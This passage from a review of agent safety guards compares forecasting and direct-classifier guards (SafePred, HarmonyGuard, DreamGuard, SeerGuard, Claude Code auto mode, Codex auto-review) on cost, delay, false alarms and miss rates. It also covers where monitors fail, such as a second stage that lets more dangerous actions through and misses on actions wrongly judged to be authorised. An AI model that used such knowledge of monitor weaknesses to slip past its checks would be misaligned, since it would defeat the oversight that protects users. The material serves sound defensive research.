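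The one encouraging exception was the grid task, where a wrong step can end the attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 77% of episodes without the simulator, 89% with optional access and 91% with required simulation. This task is the most like avoiding an irreversible mistake, but the grid has only four moves, and GPT-5 did worse with required simulation on navigation and the robot arm. The study measured task success throughout, so it tests whether agents can use foresight and provides only indirect evidence about safety.

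### Changing only the text that a judge reads

Other experiments have found that models do respond to a forecast's content. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which a fixed Gemma-4 agent chose actions less accurately with noisy forecasts than with no forecast, and more accurately with perfect ones. The paper's method therefore withholds a forecast when the predictor assigned a low average probability to its own words.

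Chen and Chen (2026) ran the most careful test of this kind in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. A model read the history, a possible action and a note about that action, then rated the action from 1 to 9 for progress on a household task. A guard's judge that sees both the context and the forecast is similar, but it rates danger instead. Only the note changed between conditions. For each of 1,590 decisions, a planning program worked out which of four actions was best.

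| Note about each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Generic text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own forecast | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| True result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True result with success and failure reversed | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| True result of a different action | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |

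The judges used the notes, since true results helped and false ones hurt. But a forecast written by the judge's own model helped no more than filler. Llama described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. The larger models predicted failure far better, but mostly for actions they already ranked last without a forecast. Llama improved by 5.0 points when given Qwen's forecasts, so a weak judge can benefit from a stronger predictor.

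Over complete tasks, the model's own forecasts did help. Qwen solved 81.3% of 134 games when it rated actions without notes, 90.3% with its own forecasts and 88.8% with true results. The forecasts were often wrong. When the agent went somewhere because it had forecast that the target object was there, the object was there only 32% of the time. But the forecasts reminded the agent of what it had already seen, so it wasted fewer steps revisiting places.

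Chen and Chen tested this explanation with a note that only repeated the agent's last observation of the place in question. The note gave Qwen two-thirds of the gain it got from forecasts, raising its solve rate to 87.3% of the games. This fraction is uncertain because the same note added only 1.5 points for Gemma, compared with 6.0 from forecasts, and each condition used a single sampling seed.

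If the same holds for danger, a guard's forecast may be most useful when it repeats information from much earlier in the trajectory. In the graphics driver case, reminding the judge that the agent had already set up lighting software for the old driver might help as much as predicting that the new driver will break that software. A guard experiment could test this by giving the judge such a reminder instead of the forecast.

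## Measured costs in tokens, delay and false alarms

A forecasting guard uses tokens and time on every action it checks, and almost all of those actions are harmless. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. Any guard built on a language model uses some tokens and time, and forecasting adds to both. Most published figures don't separate what forecasting adds from the rest.

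### What a guard costs and what the forecast adds

Zhao and colleagues measured the largest increase in tests of live agents. On digital tasks, an unguarded agent used an average of 134,711 tokens per task, and an agent with a blocking forecast used 850,448, or 6.31 times as many. On household tasks, the average rose from 44,681 to 140,806, a factor of 3.15.

These totals cover much more than the forecasts. Each check sends the history and the safety rules to the predictor again. After a block, the agent has to propose another action, which the guard also checks. A direct classifier with the same power to block would add much of the same overhead. Runs with optional forecasts used fewer tokens, at 2.14 times the unguarded total on digital tasks and only 1.02 times on household tasks, where the agents rarely asked for a forecast.

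Chen and colleagues provide a better comparison, because HarmonyGuard checks actions and returns advice without forecasting. The table shows their averages per OS-Harm task. They give no unit for the delay, but seconds per task would fit. The last column is the number of tokens divided by the success rate.

| Guard | Tokens | Delay | Success | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133,093 | 78.5 | 22% | 605,000 |
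| General safety prompt | 116,333 | 81.6 | 16% | 727,000 |
| Policies shown to the agent | 141,986 | 79.2 | 17% | 835,000 |
| HarmonyGuard | 158,841 | 234.8 | 24% | 662,000 |
| SafePred | 248,082 | 232.6 | 35% | 709,000 |
| SafePred with SafePred-8B | 223,647 | 212.5 | 23% | 972,000 |

In this test, SafePred used 56% more tokens than HarmonyGuard but took about the same time. Adding either guard roughly tripled the running time.

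A model reads its input quickly but writes its output one token at a time, so a longer prompt can add many tokens but little delay. SafePred reads more of the agent's history than HarmonyGuard does, and this extra input probably accounts for much of the 56%. A direct classifier given the same history would have to read those tokens too. A researcher would have to run the same guard on identical context, with and without the forecast, to measure how much the forecast alone adds.

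Tokens per task can also be misleading when the agent gets more done under some guards than others. The agent used fewer tokens with the general safety prompt than with no guard, probably because it gave up sooner. Per completed task, SafePred used only 7% more tokens than HarmonyGuard, although its higher success rate may come more from replanning than from forecasting.

The unguarded agents in the two studies used almost the same number of tokens, but SafePred multiplied the total by 1.9 and the guard in Zhao and colleagues' study multiplied it by 6.3, although both guards forecast in a single pass. The benchmarks differ, but a gap this large suggests that token use depends heavily on how much context each check repeats and how often the guard makes the agent retry.

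### Delay per check

Lin and colleagues timed individual checks on four benchmarks. The ranges below run from each guard's fastest benchmark average to its slowest.

| Guard | Forecast | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred | Text | 7.3–19.4 |
| GuardAgent | None | 5.3–7.0 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | None | 0.8–1.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | None | 0.13–0.45 |
| PolicyGuard | None | 0.06–0.13 |
| DreamGuard | Numerical state | 0.016–0.034 |

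The slowest and fastest guards both make forecasts, and GuardAgent takes more than five seconds without making one. Delay probably depends more on how much text a guard writes and the size of its model than on whether it makes a forecast. Over a task of 50 actions, SafePred would add more than six minutes at its typical 7.7 seconds or so per check, while DreamGuard, which averages 25 milliseconds, would add just over one second.

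SeerGuard shows that a written forecast can take less than seven seconds. Yu and colleagues measured about 1.65 seconds and 3,400 tokens per step on high-risk phone tasks, and nearly the same on low-risk ones. The initial check of the user's instruction, which runs once per task, added 0.44 seconds and about 740 tokens. These figures come from only six tasks.

When Yu and colleagues added SeerGuard, the average running time over the full benchmark fell from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes per task. SeerGuard ends a task as soon as it finds a risky action, which saves the remaining steps. Some of the saving came from skipping legitimate work, because SeerGuard also refused about 17% of the low-risk tasks. In this benchmark, 60% of the tasks are high-risk, but in ordinary use nearly every task should run to the end, and SeerGuard would add about 50 seconds to a 30-step task.

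### False alarms when danger is rare

A false alarm rate that looks low on a benchmark can still produce mostly wrong alarms in use. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* is the risk recall and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the labelling test on recorded WASP steps, SafePred flagged 4.5% of safe steps and the direct classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged 2.5%. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous and that each guard catches 90 of them. At the measured rates, SafePred would also raise about 4,500 false alarms and the classifier about 2,500, so only 2% of SafePred's alarms and 3.5% of the classifier's would be correct.

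Better recall barely improves precision. If a guard caught every dangerous action at a 4.5% false alarm rate, still only 2.2% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A forecast would therefore improve precision more by clearing harmless actions than by finding a few more dangerous ones.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the guard does next. SeerGuard abandons the task after an alarm. If errors were independent, a harmless task of 50 actions would have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 4.5% per action, and a 72% chance at 2.5%. Real errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, which would lower these figures. Letting the agent retry loses less work but requires another proposal and another check.

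People who receive too many harmless alarms can stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it acts. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

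### Making the forecast cheaper

Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large model's forecasts, can reduce the compute needed for forecasting. Chen and colleagues trained SafePred-8B, the small predictor in the cost table, this way in 36 GPU hours on the output of three large models. Its results on OS-Harm were close to HarmonyGuard's.

SafePred-8B reduced tokens by only 10% and delay by 9%, because it reads the same long prompt. It saves money mainly because each token is cheaper. Relative to no guard, SafePred-8B added about 90,600 tokens per task, and HarmonyGuard, running on Qwen3-Max, added about 25,700. If the guards used all of those extra tokens, SafePred-8B would be cheaper than HarmonyGuard only if its tokens cost less than 28% as much as Qwen3-Max's. That is plausible for an 8-billion-parameter model. SafePred-8B was trained on examples from OS-Harm, the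 benchmark it was tested on, so it might do worse elsewhere.

Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026), in *Describe-Then-Act*, applied distillation to robot arms. Their system, DILLO, is a language model with 1 or 4 billion parameters. It reads the planned movements and the internal state of the program that controls the robot, without looking at the scene, then writes a short description of the outcome and a verdict. A larger model that could see what happened in a simulator wrote the training descriptions.

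DILLO took 0.26 seconds per decision with the smaller model and 0.38 with the larger one. Forewarn, an earlier system that simulates the visual future, takes 3.70 seconds on a more powerful graphics card. The controller takes about 0.01 seconds, so even DILLO accounts for nearly all the decision time. On one set of tasks, though, DILLO shortened the average episode by 36%, which recovered much of that time.

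Pappa and colleagues report a verdict accuracy of 91.4% for the larger model, averaged over three tasks from one benchmark. The average across all eight settings in their results is 88.5%. A negative verdict means that a movement stalls, is erratic or leads towards failure, so it covers more than danger. DILLO also doesn't always stop the robot, which carries out one of its original proposals if all five candidates get a negative verdict.

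On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 varied tasks, strict filtering rejected too many actions and reduced success by 4.4%, while moderate filtering raised it by 1.7%. DILLO needs new training for each controller architecture and access to the controller's internal state, which a developer can't get when the agent is a commercial model behind an interface. The comparison with Forewarn shows that forecasting in text is faster than simulating images, but it doesn't show whether a model that gave only the verdict would have been as accurate and even faster.

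DreamGuard saves the most time because it generates no text, but this means it gives no explanation to an agent that needs a safer plan. Lin and colleagues also suggest recalibrating its alarm thresholds on data from each new setting, which is extra work not counted in the 25 milliseconds.

### Simulating only some actions

A designer can also keep the full written forecast and use it less often. A cheap direct check looks at every action and passes only the uncertain or irreversible ones to the simulator. If the direct check costs *D*, simulation costs *S*, and the direct check passes on a share *q* of actions, then

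average cost per action = *D* + *qS*

On SafetyDrift, Llama Guard 4 took 0.13 seconds per check and SafePred took 7.7. If Llama Guard 4 sent 10% of actions to SafePred, the average delay would be 0.13 + 0.1 × 7.7 = 0.90 seconds, 88% less than simulating every action with SafePred. The combination would save time unless Llama Guard 4 sent more than 98% of actions to SafePred.

Running the simulator only on actions the direct check flags lowers recall, because the simulator can't catch dangerous actions that the check has cleared. If the direct check flags 90% of dangerous actions and the simulator catches 90% of those, the pair catches 81%. Even a small loss of recall can outweigh the savings. Suppose simulation costs 1 cent per action and a direct check costs 0.05 cents. If the check flags 10% of all actions (*q* = 10%), the combination costs 0.15 cents per action and saves 0.85 cents. If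 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the direct check wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous actions that simulation would have caught, the combination lets through one extra dangerous action in 10,000. Over those 10,000 actions it saves $85, so simulating everything is cheaper if the average harm from a missed action exceeds $85. This leaves out the costs of delay and false alarms, which could be larger than the token bill.

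The direct check is also most likely to clear the actions that most need simulation. A graphics driver update that breaks an earlier setup looks routine, and a direct classifier may be confident that it is safe, so simulating only the uncertain cases would miss it. A fixed rule that sends every system-wide installation, deletion or payment to the simulator would help, but it would increase *q*. In the example above, doubling *q* to 20% raises the cost to 0.25 cents, which is still a quarter of the cost of simulating everything.

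Chen and colleagues also recommend using predictive and reactive guards together, though they didn't test a setup where one screens actions for the other.

### Approval classifiers in coding agents

Some coding agents already use selective checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier replaces most requests for human approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), reading files and editing files inside the project normally skip the classifier. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through it.

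The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model is instructed to block when in doubt and outputs a single yes-or-no token. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all the processing from the first.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Dangerous actions missed, 52 real cases | Data theft missed, 1,000 synthetic cases |
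|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear an alarm but can't raise one, so it always trades recall for fewer interruptions. If 1 in 1,000 of the checked actions were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms per 100,000 actions and let through about ten more dangerous actions. The share of correct alarms would rise from about 1% to 17%. That is a good trade if a miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, but deleting a production database could easily do more harm than 780 retries. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

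The second stage is closer to direct classification with reasoning than to consequence simulation. Its instructions include judging an action's real-world impact, but the steps are to check block rules, exceptions and the user's intent, with no separate forecast. A forecast might not have prevented most of the misses, because in the majority of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" did not clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

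In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans and stopped charging users of those plans for the classifier's tokens. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. These commands were clearly dangerous, so they should be easier to recognise than the real cases in the earlier test.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead limits its checks by working inside a sandbox and needing approval only to cross the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies those crossings in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer's policy covers destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. The reviewer therefore has to consider consequences, but reviews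 happen only when an action could have effects outside the sandbox.

Anthropic has since improved its classifier by giving it more facts about the environment. The classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public or private before an upload. After such changes, the miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Looking up whether a destination is public takes far less computation than writing a forecast, and the answer doesn't depend on the accuracy of a model's prediction.
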